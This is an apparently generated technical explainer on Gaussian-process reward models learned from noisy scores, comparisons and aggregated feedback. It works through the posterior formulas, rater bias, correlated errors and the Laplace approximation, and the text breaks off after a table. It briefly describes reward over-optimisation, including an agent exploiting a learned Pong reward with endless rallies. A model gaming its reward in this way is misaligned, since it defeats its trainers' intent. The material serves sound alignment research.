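# Gaussian-process uncertainty in reward learning from noisy and aggregated feedback

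## Rewards learned from feedback, and the Gaussian process

In reward learning, a machine-learning system estimates from people's judgements what counts as good behaviour, then trains on that estimate. A Gaussian process is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered and unreliable measurements. At every point it gives an estimate and a measure of how far off the estimate may be. When the function is a reward, this measure gives the people training the system some indication of where the estimate is based on evidence and where it is close to a guess.

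### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses action y in state x with probability π(y | x). For a robot arm, x might be a camera image and y a movement of the joints. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, and a rollout is an attempt sampled from the policy during training.

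The reward function r measures how good a state, action, response or trajectory is, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. Evolutionary search uses a fitness function for the same purpose. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as wing shapes or computer programs, and breeds new ones from those that score best. A single fitness evaluation may require a long simulation.

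The rules of an arcade game supply the reward, but most tasks outside games have no ready-made reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is unclear how to write "clean" as a formula over camera pixels. A simple substitute, such as rewarding the robot for leaving fewer objects on the table, would give the highest reward to a robot that sweeps everything onto the floor.

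A person can recognise a clean table at a glance, but cannot watch the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that a policy may need. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a small number of human judgements and used them to fit a reward model, an estimate of the reward function. The reward model then scored the rest of the practice. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 judgements, which took less than an hour to collect.

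This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu and colleagues describe three stages for language models. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from the first-stage policy. The reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

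Feedback can also come from an automatic judge. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes one that scores agents as they operate computer software. Automatic judges are cheaper than human annotators, but they also make mistakes, so the reward still has to be estimated.

### Three kinds of feedback

The simplest feedback is a noisy score, like a guest's star rating of a hotel. Of two guests who slept in the same room, one may give it three stars and the other five. In the usual model, the score equals the true reward r(x) plus a random error.

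A comparison identifies the better of two options without scoring either. An optician who asks which of two lenses is clearer is collecting comparisons, and most patients would struggle to rate either lens out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons largely because their raters gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. To test whether comparisons lose information, they fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to fit. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

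Aggregated feedback is one label for the sum or average of several rewards that nobody observes separately. Similarly, a shopper who keeps only the totals from supermarket receipts can infer little about the price of the cheese from one total, but several totals for overlapping baskets can be enough to work it out. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study the case where the learner sees only the sum of all rewards along a trajectory. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, use a cruder label, a single bit that marks the whole trajectory as good or bad. They argue that in driving and robotics this is easier to provide than a reward for each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies the intermediate case, with one label for each segment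 of a trajectory.

*SeekJudge* labels each attempt with the average of its step scores rather than the sum, because a sum would give longer attempts more reward just for taking more steps. Every step in an attempt, good or bad, then gets the same training signal.

The kinds of feedback can also be combined. In the 2017 experiments, raters compared video clips one to two seconds long. The reward model computed a clip's value as the sum of the rewards within it, so each answer was a comparison of two totals.

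Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If a is better by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, about 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins.

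The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can never reveal the reward's absolute level. The formula also implies frequent errors when the options are close. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of people and drew 300,000 comparisons from the formula. An error-free judge would have labelled 33.6% of them differently. Real raters may make more errors on easy cases than the formula predicts, because its error rate falls towards zero as the gap widens, while people still sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time.

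### Why a single best estimate is not enough

An ordinary reward model outputs one number for each response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained in the usual way on Bradley–Terry comparisons gives no indication of how uncertain that number is. This matters because training a policy is a search for high scores, which tends to find responses whose scores are too high. If a thousand responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are random, the response with the top score is the one with the largest error in its favour.

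Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quantify this effect in a simple case. If the score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of score corresponds on average to Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true reward. When the errors vary as much as the rewards do, half of any gain in score is, on average, error.

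In that simple case the true reward keeps rising, but in their experiments it did not. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Training that raises the reward model's score while the true reward falls is called reward over-optimisation.

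The decline was regular enough to predict. One method they tested was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. The large model's score then followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls from there on. The team chose this formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The "truth" in these experiments is another model's opinion, so they do not show where the peak would lie with human judges. The general pattern has turned up with human-designed rewards as well. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game of Pong only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the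 agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about inputs unlike its training data, and optimisation leads a policy towards such inputs. A measure of uncertainty would show when the policy had reached them. The section "Training a policy when the reward is uncertain" discusses whether to lower the reward or stop when that happens.

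Uncertainty estimates are also useful because labels cost money. In the 2017 study, contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost an estimated $36 or so at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Collecting more labels at random also brings diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues found that the best true reward a policy could reach rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted their results nearly as well, but it also less than doubles over that range. Their theory assumes that the experimenter picks the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers may or may not work better, but it requires knowing where the reward model is unsure.

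The kind of uncertainty also matters. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign even odds in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word (it is "head"), but no amount of study would settle the toss. Uncertainty that more information would remove is called epistemic, and the kind that remains is called aleatoric, or noise.

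A reward model might give two responses an even chance of being preferred because a thousand raters split evenly, or because nobody has rated anything similar. More labels are worth buying only in the second case.

Whether uncertainty is irreducible noise or something the model could learn to reduce depends on what information the model has. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap when the learner has one feature of each item and separate cleanly when it has a second. By the same reasoning, disagreement among raters is noise to a reward model that has no information about who is rating, but a model with that information can learn to predict some of the disagreement.

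### The kernel and the Gaussian process

No finite set of labels covers every input, so estimating the reward requires an assumption about how the rewards of different inputs are related. This assumption is expressed as a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between r(x) and r(x′) before any feedback arrives. When k(x, x′) is large, the two rewards tend to be high or low together, so a label for one is evidence about the other. The label gives no information about the other reward if k(x, x′) is zero.

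A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use as their example:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) ‖x − x′‖²).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs, and κ sets how quickly covariance falls with distance. With κ = 1, an input has covariance 1 with itself, 0.61 with an input at distance 1, and 0.01 with one at distance 3. With a larger κ, each label affects predictions in a smaller neighbourhood. This kernel strongly favours smooth functions, so it suits a reward that changes gradually and does badly where changing one character can break a working program.

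There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts, so for language models x is usually an embedding, the vector a neural network uses to represent the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list embedding sizes from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model to 12,288 in GPT-3. The kernel then encodes the assumption that responses with nearby embeddings have similar rewards, which can be false and has to be checked against data.

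A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean, which most authors set to zero, and a kernel specify it completely. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ it states that

(r(x₁), …, r(xₙ)) ~ N(0, K), where Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Before any labels arrive, this distribution is the prior. Suppose a cook wants to learn how much a diner likes soup with 1, 2 or 10 grams of salt, and uses the kernel above with κ = 1. The prior gives the first two soups a correlation of 0.61, so the diner will probably like both or dislike both. The third has almost no correlation with either. If the diner enjoys the soup with 1 gram, the estimate for 2 grams should go up and become less uncertain, while the estimate for 10 grams stays as uncertain as it was. The next section gives the formulas for both changes. The cook doesn't have to choose a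 shape for the enjoyment curve, such as a straight line or a hump, because the prior only specifies how smooth the curve is likely to be.

Gaussian processes also suit reward learning because sums, averages and differences of jointly normal quantities are themselves normal. A prior over the rewards of single steps therefore determines a prior over the total for a trajectory, and over the gap between two responses, with no extra assumptions. Feedback on single steps, whole trajectories and pairs of responses can then inform a single estimate of the reward function.

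### Origins

The method began in mining, where Danie Krige, a South African engineer, wanted to estimate gold grades across the Witwatersrand reef from a few boreholes. In the early 1960s the French mathematician Georges Matheron built a general theory on Krige's work, and geostatisticians still call the method kriging. Machine-learning researchers took up the same mathematics in the 1990s, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006) gave it a systematic textbook treatment in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. By then Chu and Ghahramani had extended it from measurements to comparisons, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds on the work that followed. During the 2010s roboticists and developers of spoken dialogue systems began to model human ratings with Gaussian processes, since each robot or telephone agent could collect only a few ratings.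 The most recent applications are to language models, for which Hahami and colleagues name two practical ways to estimate the uncertainty in rewards: train several reward models and measure their disagreement, or place a normal distribution over the weights of a single model's last layer. The last-layer method amounts to a Gaussian process whose kernel is an inner product of embeddings. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates a range of such methods in one framework, measuring both how well they predict people's choices and how well calibrated their confidence bounds are.

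## Estimating a reward function from noisy scores

Scores are the easiest feedback to learn from, because a Gaussian process then has exact formulas for both the estimate and its uncertainty. The model is

yᵢ = r(xᵢ) + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, σ²),

where yᵢ is the score a rater gives to input xᵢ, and σ² is the noise variance. The simplest version makes each error εᵢ independent of the reward and of every other error.

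### One score and three inputs

Suppose a language model has written two similar summaries of a news article, A and B, and a limerick, C. Before anyone rates them, each reward has mean 0 and variance 1. Under the kernel, A's reward has a covariance of 0.8 with B's and 0.1 with C's. The noise in the scores has variance 0.25, and a rater gives A a score of 1.

Scores for A have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the reward accounts for 1/1.25 of that, or 80%. The best estimate of A's reward is therefore 80% of its score, or 0.8, and the remaining variance is 1 − 1²/1.25 = 0.2. The same ratio of reward variance to score variance appears in Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation.

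A's score is also evidence about B. The noise is independent of B's reward, so the covariance between B's reward and A's score is the kernel value, 0.8. Dividing by the variance of the score gives 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, which is how much the estimate for B rises per point of score. B's variance falls by 0.8²/1.25 = 0.512. The same calculation barely changes the estimate or variance for C.

| Input | Covariance with A | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
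|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.488 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.992 |

With n scores, the same calculation uses vectors and matrices. For a prior mean of zero, the general result in Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, becomes

m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

Here m(x) is the posterior mean and v(x) is the posterior variance. The vector y holds the scores, and kₓ holds the covariances between the reward at x and the reward at each rated input. The covariance matrix of the scores is K + σ²I, where K is the covariance matrix of the rewards at the rated inputs and σ²I adds the noise variance σ² to each diagonal entry. The posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to observing the scores.

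The matrix inverse prevents double counting. Summaries A and B are so alike that their scores carry much of the same information, so if a rater scores B as well, the weight of A's score in the estimate of A falls from 0.8 to 0.66, and B's score gets a weight of 0.22.

Repeated ratings of one input reduce the noise. The average of four independent ratings of A has a noise variance of 0.25/4 = 0.0625, and A's posterior variance falls from 0.2 to about 0.059. B's falls only from 0.488 to 0.398. Even a million ratings of A would leave B with a variance of 0.36, because the two summaries are not identical. (An average over different inputs needs another formula, which "Learning from totals and averages" gives.)

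The posterior variance measures uncertainty about the reward, not about the next score. After one rating of A, the posterior variance of its reward is 0.2, which is epistemic. The next rater's score also has noise with variance 0.25, so its total variance is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

### Why contradictory scores leave the variance unchanged

The scores y appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not the posterior variance. So if the kernel and noise variance are fixed, the variance depends on which inputs people rated, not on the scores they gave.

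Suppose A and B both get a score of 1. Each then has a posterior mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.165. If A instead gets 3 and B gets −3, the means move to 1.33 and −1.33, but both variances are still 0.165. Under the model, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.95, so a gap of 6 should practically never happen. Someone who heard such opposite opinions of two near-identical summaries would probably become less sure of both, but the Gaussian process gives each a lower variance than it did with only one score.

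This follows because the kernel fixes how similar A and B are and σ² fixes how noisy the raters are, and the model takes both as known. Under the model, contradictory scores can therefore only be due to noise. The property lets an experimenter calculate how much a batch of ratings will reduce the variance before collecting them, but it also makes the variance a poor guide to disagreement among raters.

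Wong, Zhang and Chen (2023), in *Multiple output samples per input in a single-output Gaussian process*, faced this problem when grading spoken English. Their data came from native Mandarin speakers reading English sentences aloud, with 2,500 sentences for training and 2,500 for testing. Five raters scored the pronunciation of each sentence from 0 to 10. The team wanted to predict both the average and the spread of the five scores.

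They compared a Gaussian process trained on the average score for each sentence with one trained on all five scores. The two predicted the average about equally well, with mean squared errors of 1.149 and 1.130. Training on all five scores reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual score distributions from 3.10 to 0.65. Because the posterior formulas are nearly the same, the improvement must come from the fitted settings. The first model probably learned the noise in an average of five scores, which is too small to describe a single rater. The second model still can't identify which sentences the raters disagree on, because the scores affect its variance only through settings shared by all sentences.

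Entering every repeated rating as a separate data point makes the matrix five times as wide, and the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Wong and colleagues also showed that, once σ² is fixed, it is enough to enter each input once, with its average score and a noise variance of σ²/R, where R is the number of ratings. This reduced the processor time for predictions on the whole test set from 8,476 seconds to 138.

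### Choosing the kernel

The example above assumed covariances of 0.8 and 0.1. In practice, covariances come from a kernel and its length scale ℓ, the distance over which rewards stay similar. The squared-exponential kernel is the Gaussian kernel of the previous section with κ = 1/ℓ². The main alternatives are the Matérn kernels, which have a parameter α for smoothness. In the table, u is the distance between two inputs divided by ℓ.

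| Kernel | Formula | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, α = 1/2 | e^(−u) | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Matérn, α = 3/2 | (1 + √3u) e^(−√3u) | 0.987 | 0.483 | 0.034 |
| Matérn, α = 5/2 | (1 + √5u + 5u²/3) e^(−√5u) | 0.992 | 0.524 | 0.028 |
| Squared-exponential | e^(−u²/2) | 0.995 | 0.607 | 0.011 |

In practice, the kernels differ most at short distances. With α = 1/2, the reward function is jagged, and two inputs a tenth of a length scale apart can still have noticeably different rewards. As α grows, the Matérn kernel approaches the squared-exponential kernel, which gives infinitely differentiable reward functions.

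A smoother kernel gives smaller posterior variances from the same scores. According to a bound that Kanagawa and colleagues review, the posterior standard deviation under a Matérn kernel shrinks like n^(−α/D) for n noise-free scores on an evenly spaced grid, where α is the kernel's smoothness and D is the number of input dimensions. In one dimension, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many scores if α = 1/2, but only 1.3 times as many if α = 5/2. This faster reduction comes entirely from assuming a smoother reward. If the true reward is rougher than assumed, the posterior variances will be too small.

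The length scale ℓ matters at least as much. Suppose the covariances in the example came from a squared-exponential kernel. Doubling ℓ would raise the covariance between the summary A and the limerick C from 0.1 to 0.56. The single score for A would then raise the estimate for the limerick from 0.08 to 0.45 and cut its variance from 0.992 to 0.747, although nobody has rated a limerick. Halving ℓ would raise the variance of B, the near-identical summary, from 0.488 to 0.866.

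The choice of kernel family can make little difference to predictions. Cohn and Specia (2013), in *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, predicted how much correction a machine translation would need, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used 17 simple features of each sentence, such as its length. Guessing the training average gave a mean absolute error of 0.828. The squared-exponential kernel with a separate length scale for each feature did best, at 0.668, and a Matérn kernel with α = 5/2 came close, at 0.677. Using one length scale for all features raised the squared-exponential's error to 0.681, a slightly larger difference than that between the two kernels. The comparison covers only the errors of the estimates, and two kernels with equally good means can still have very different variances.

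### Fitting the settings to the scores

The usual way to set the length scale and noise variance is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gave to the observed scores before seeing them. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, writes its logarithm as

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures how well the scores fit the assumed covariances. The second is a complexity penalty that grows with the range of scores the model allows. Since the probabilities of all possible scores must add up to 1, a model that allows almost any scores gives little probability to each possibility.

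The original kernel gives summaries A and B a covariance of 0.8, while a rougher kernel might give them 0.1. If both summaries score 1, the original kernel makes the scores 1.7 times as probable as the rougher kernel does. If the scores are 1 and −1, the rougher kernel makes them 3 times as probable. The penalty term favours the original kernel by 0.26 in both cases, but with opposite scores the fit term favours the rougher kernel by 1.35.

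Fitting therefore lets contradictory scores affect the variance after all. Switching to the rougher kernel raises A's posterior variance from 0.165 to 0.200. Raising σ² would also explain the contradiction, and two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Repeated ratings of a single input make it possible to tell, because the input's reward is the same each time, so any spread must be noise.

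The preference for simple explanations resembles Occam's razor. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, found the effect in every model they analysed that was equivalent to a Gaussian process, when they measured the complexity of the functions rather than of the machinery that produces them. This preference doesn't rule out overfitting. The blog post *Rasmussen and Williams never said that Gaussian processes resolve the problem* (2018) points out that Bayesian inference avoids overfitting by design only when the problems it is applied to are distributed as the prior assumes. A model with dozens of length scales and only a few scores can still fit chance patterns in the data. The posterior formulas also treat the fitted settings as exactly right, so v(x) leaves out any uncertainty about them.

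The marginal likelihood may also have several peaks, which can make its maximum hard to find. Cohn and Specia fitted simple models first and used those solutions as starting points for the complicated ones, which they found more reliable than starting at random. The main alternative to maximizing the marginal likelihood is to hold back some scores and choose the settings that predict them best. Ordinary cross-validation measures only the error of the estimate, so scoring the whole predicted distribution is better when the variances matter.

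### The same estimate without a prior

Kernel ridge regression gives the same estimate with no mention of probability. It looks for the function f that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖².

The first part penalises differences between f and the scores. The norm ‖f‖, defined by the kernel, measures how rough and how large f is, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. With λ = σ²/n, the solution is exactly the posterior mean of the Gaussian process, a result that goes back to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. The example has one score, so λ = 0.25 and the estimate for A is again 0.8. Anyone who already fits rewards with this form of penalised least squares can keep their estimates and add the variance formula.

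Someone who rejects the prior can still use the variance to bound the error. Kanagawa and colleagues show that if the scores have no noise and the true reward has a finite norm, the error at x is at most ‖r‖√v(x). If the norm is 5, for example, the estimate can be off by up to five posterior standard deviations. Nobody knows the norm of a human reward function, so in practice the bound can rank inputs by how wrong the estimate could be, but it can't put a number on the error.

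### Noise that varies

Some raters make larger errors than others, and some things are harder to rate. Replacing σ²I in the formulas with a diagonal matrix that has a separate variance for each score can account for both differences. *Identifying Reliable Annotations for Large Scale Image Segmentation* (2015) uses such a matrix to give less weight to doubtful labels. Suppose a careful rater with noise variance 0.25 and a hasty one with variance 1 both score summary A. The careful score gets four times the weight of the hasty one, and A's posterior variance is 0.167. The careful score alone would have given 0.2, so the hasty score still reduces the variance.

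The harder problem is estimating the variances. One approach is to estimate a single variance for each rater. *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) describes earlier work that did this for numerical labels. A rater whose scores are often far from the fitted function gets a large variance and therefore has little influence on the fit.

If the noise depends on the input, a second Gaussian process can model the logarithm of the noise variance, which keeps the variance positive and gives similar inputs similar noise levels. Repeated ratings of the same input help a great deal, because without them an unexpected score could be either noise or a real local change in the reward. A few repeats per input are not enough on their own, since even with five normally distributed ratings, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true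 variance. The second process therefore has to pool information across inputs.

Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, combined both ideas for simulations of manufacturing and epidemics, and found a way to do the calculation with only as much computation as the distinct inputs require. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) describes existing methods as generally working well on small or repeated samples but scaling poorly to large, detailed maps with complicated noise. Large reward datasets with one label per response may well pose a similar problem.

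### Raters with their own standards

A harsh rater isn't a noisy one. If rater j adds the same amount bⱼ to every score, the model becomes

yᵢ = r(xᵢ) + bⱼ + εᵢ, with bⱼ ~ N(0, τ²).

Any two scores from one rater then have an extra covariance of τ², which is added to the matrix alongside K. With τ² = 0.25, a hundred ratings of summary A by one person leave the variance of A's reward at 0.202, about the same as a single rating from someone known to have no bias. Asking that person to rate B as well is more useful, because the bias cancels out of the difference between the two scores. Having several people rate some of the same inputs helps to estimate the biases themselves. Comparing their scores won't reveal an error that all raters share, which is covered in "Testing whether the uncertainty can be trusted".

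Real raters often differ by more than a constant. For example, one translator may object more to clumsy grammar and another to poor word choice. Cohn and Specia therefore gave each rater their own reward function and estimated from the data how similar the functions were. Their kernel is k(x, x′) for scores from two different raters and (1 + a)k(x, x′) for scores from the same rater. All raters share one function when a = 0, and their functions become more independent as a increases.

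They tested this on two sets of English-to-Spanish machine translations. In the first, three professional translators scored how much correction each sentence needed, with 1,832 sentences for training and 422 for testing. The second recorded how long eight people (five professionals and three students) took to correct translations, with 1,300 examples for training and 300 for testing. Only 20 translations in the second set went to all eight people. The table gives the mean absolute error in predicting each individual's scores or times.

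| Model | Effort score, 3 raters | Log of seconds per word, 8 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Training average | 0.854 | 0.560 |
| One function for everyone | 0.725 | 0.583 |
| One function, separate noise for each rater | 0.705 | 0.493 |
| Separate function for each rater | 0.706 | 0.509 |
| Related functions | 0.697 | 0.482 |

For editing times, pooling everyone's data was worse than guessing the average. Using separate noise variances removed most of the extra error. Related functions did best in both experiments, though on the effort scores they were only slightly better than one function with separate noise. The fitted value of a was 0.01 for the effort scores, which means that the three translators mostly agreed, while the functions fitted to the editing times were much more independent. Adding the identities of the sentence and translation system further reduced the error on the times, to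 0.459.

Modelling the raters with related functions also reduced the number of labels needed. With 500 training scores, these functions had an error of 0.708 on the effort scores, about the same as separate functions trained on the full set. The study didn't check the posterior variances, so its results support using rater-specific models to improve estimates but don't show whether the uncertainty improved too.

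A system trained on such a model still needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how to combine the raters' functions. The obvious choice is to average them. In the first experiment, this predicted the translators' average score better than a model trained directly on that average, with an error of 0.659 against 0.668. But Cohn and Specia argue that differing judgements of language can be equally valid, in which case the average may not match any rater's view.

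### Correlated errors

Averaging four ratings cut the noise variance to a quarter because their errors were independent. Raters who learned from the same guidelines, or automatic judges built on the same language model, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of R ratings of one input has noise variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains R variances of σ² and R(R − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by R² gives

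Var(average error) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/R).

The second part disappears as R grows, but the first remains. With ρ = 0.5, four ratings of summary A reduce its posterior variance to 0.135, compared with 0.059 if the errors were independent, and no number of ratings can bring it below 0.111. R correlated ratings are equivalent to R/(1 + (R − 1)ρ) independent ones, so at ρ = 0.2, a hundred ratings are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

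A model that wrongly assumes independence will be badly overconfident. After a hundred ratings with ρ = 0.5, its variance for A would be 0.0025 instead of the correct 0.112. The spread of the ratings doesn't reveal this, because shared errors don't make raters disagree. On average, the sample variance of the ratings is only σ²(1 − ρ).

If the correlations are known, they go into the off-diagonal entries of the noise matrix, and the posterior formulas still hold. Estimating them requires many inputs with several ratings each. Álvarez-Meza, Orozco-Gutiérrez and Álvarez propose a model that estimates the correlations and lets each rater's accuracy vary with the input, since a rater may know more about cooking than chemistry.

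### Outliers

Under normally distributed noise, enormous errors are practically impossible, so the model attributes an absurd score to the reward itself. If a rater means to give summary A a 1 but types 10, A's estimated reward becomes 8, while its posterior variance is still 0.2. The mistake also shifts the estimates for similar inputs, raising B's to 6.4.

The standard remedy is a noise distribution with heavier tails, usually Student's t:

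p(y | r) ∝ (1 + (y − r)²/(νs²))^(−(ν + 1)/2).

Here s is the scale, and the degrees of freedom ν control how common extreme errors are. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the normal. With ν = 4 and s = 0.5, the most probable reward for A after a score of 2 is 1.63, almost the same as the 1.6 that normal noise gives. After a score of 10, the most probable reward is 0.52, because under this model a typing error explains the score better than a wonderful summary does.

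*Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood* (2011) explains that with Student-t noise the posterior has no closed form, and that a common approximation, expectation propagation, may fail to converge. The toolbox in *Bayesian Modeling with Gaussian Processes using the GPstuff Toolbox* (2012) offers two approximations as well as random sampling. *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression* (2023) instead keeps normal noise but replaces the usual way of updating on the data with a robust loss function, which limits the effect of outliers and preserves a closed-form posterior.

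Both remedies assume that a score far from the others is probably a mistake, such as a typing error or a careless click. But if nine raters like a medical answer and the tenth, a pharmacist, gives it the lowest possible score because the dose is dangerous, a robust model will discount that score. It's worth having someone read the most extreme scores before the model discounts them.

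## Learning from comparisons

Learning from comparisons uses the same prior on the reward function as learning from scores, but a different likelihood (the probability of the observed feedback given the rewards). A rater who picks one of two summaries gives no number for either, so the exact posterior formulas of the previous section no longer apply.

Chu and Ghahramani's model of 2005 is still the standard one. It assumes that a rater forms a noisy score for each option, as before, but reports only which score is higher. If each score has noise variance σ², the difference between the two errors has variance 2σ², and

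P(a beats b) = Φ(z), with z = (r(a) − r(b)) / √(2σ²).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and the formula is called the probit likelihood. Gumbel-distributed errors would give the Bradley–Terry formula instead. The two curves have nearly the same shape, so the choice usually has little effect on the estimates. In either model, a rater's harshness cancels out because it lowers both scores equally.

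### The Laplace approximation

The rewards of summaries A and B from the previous section each have variance 1, their covariance is 0.8, and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. Before any feedback, the gap r(A) − r(B) has mean 0 and variance 0.4. If a rater then prefers A, Bayes' rule gives a posterior density for the gap that is proportional to its normal prior times Φ(gap/√0.5). This posterior is lopsided rather than normal, because a win for A makes a large lead for B very unlikely but does not limit how far ahead A might be.

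Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three steps of the calculation.

The first step is to find the most probable rewards r̂ for the compared inputs, which are those that minimise

S(r) = ½ rᵀK⁻¹r − Σₙ log Φ(zₙ).

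The first term penalises rewards that are improbable under the kernel, and the second penalises rewards that would make the raters' choices improbable. S has a single minimum, which Newton's method usually finds in a few iterations.

The second step is to measure the curvature at r̂. Comparison n contributes

cₙ = (λₙ² + zₙλₙ) / (2σ²), with λₙ = φ(zₙ)/Φ(zₙ),

where φ is the standard normal density. A matrix C collects these contributions. Each cₙ is added to the diagonal entries of the two options compared and subtracted from the two entries that link them.

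The third step is to read off the posterior. The rewards of the compared inputs have mean r̂ and covariance (K⁻¹ + C)⁻¹, and for a new input x

m(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹r̂

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + C⁻¹)⁻¹kₓ.

The variance formula is the same as for scores, with C⁻¹ in place of σ²I. C has no inverse, because comparisons give no information about the overall level of the rewards. Menn and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible.

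In the example, the most probable gap is 0.307. The comparison adds c = 1.06 to the inverse of the gap's variance, raising it from 1/0.4 = 2.5 to 3.56, so the variance falls from 0.4 to 0.281.

The exact variance is 0.287. It would have been 0.222 if the rater had revealed the difference between the two scores. When two options have equal estimates, the first comparison between them always reduces the variance of the gap by 2/π, or 64%, of the amount that revealing the difference would. That is a lot for one bit of information, but later comparisons of the same pair are less informative if the model can already predict the answer.

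With comparisons, unlike with scores, the posterior variance depends on what the raters said, because zₙ appears in the curvature. The exact variance of the gap falls to 0.238 if a second rater also prefers A, and to 0.201 if the second rater prefers B. One win each makes a large gap unlikely in either direction, while two wins for A leave open how much better A is. Contradictory comparisons therefore reduce the variance more than consistent ones do, so a low variance again doesn't show that raters agree.

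### What better approximations gain

The Laplace approximation works well in the example because the raters are fairly noisy. With nearly error-free raters, it does badly even after one comparison:

| Noise variance σ² | Mean gap, exact | Mean gap, Laplace | Variance, exact | Variance, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.336 | 0.307 | 0.287 | 0.281 |
| 0.0025 | 0.502 | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.063 |

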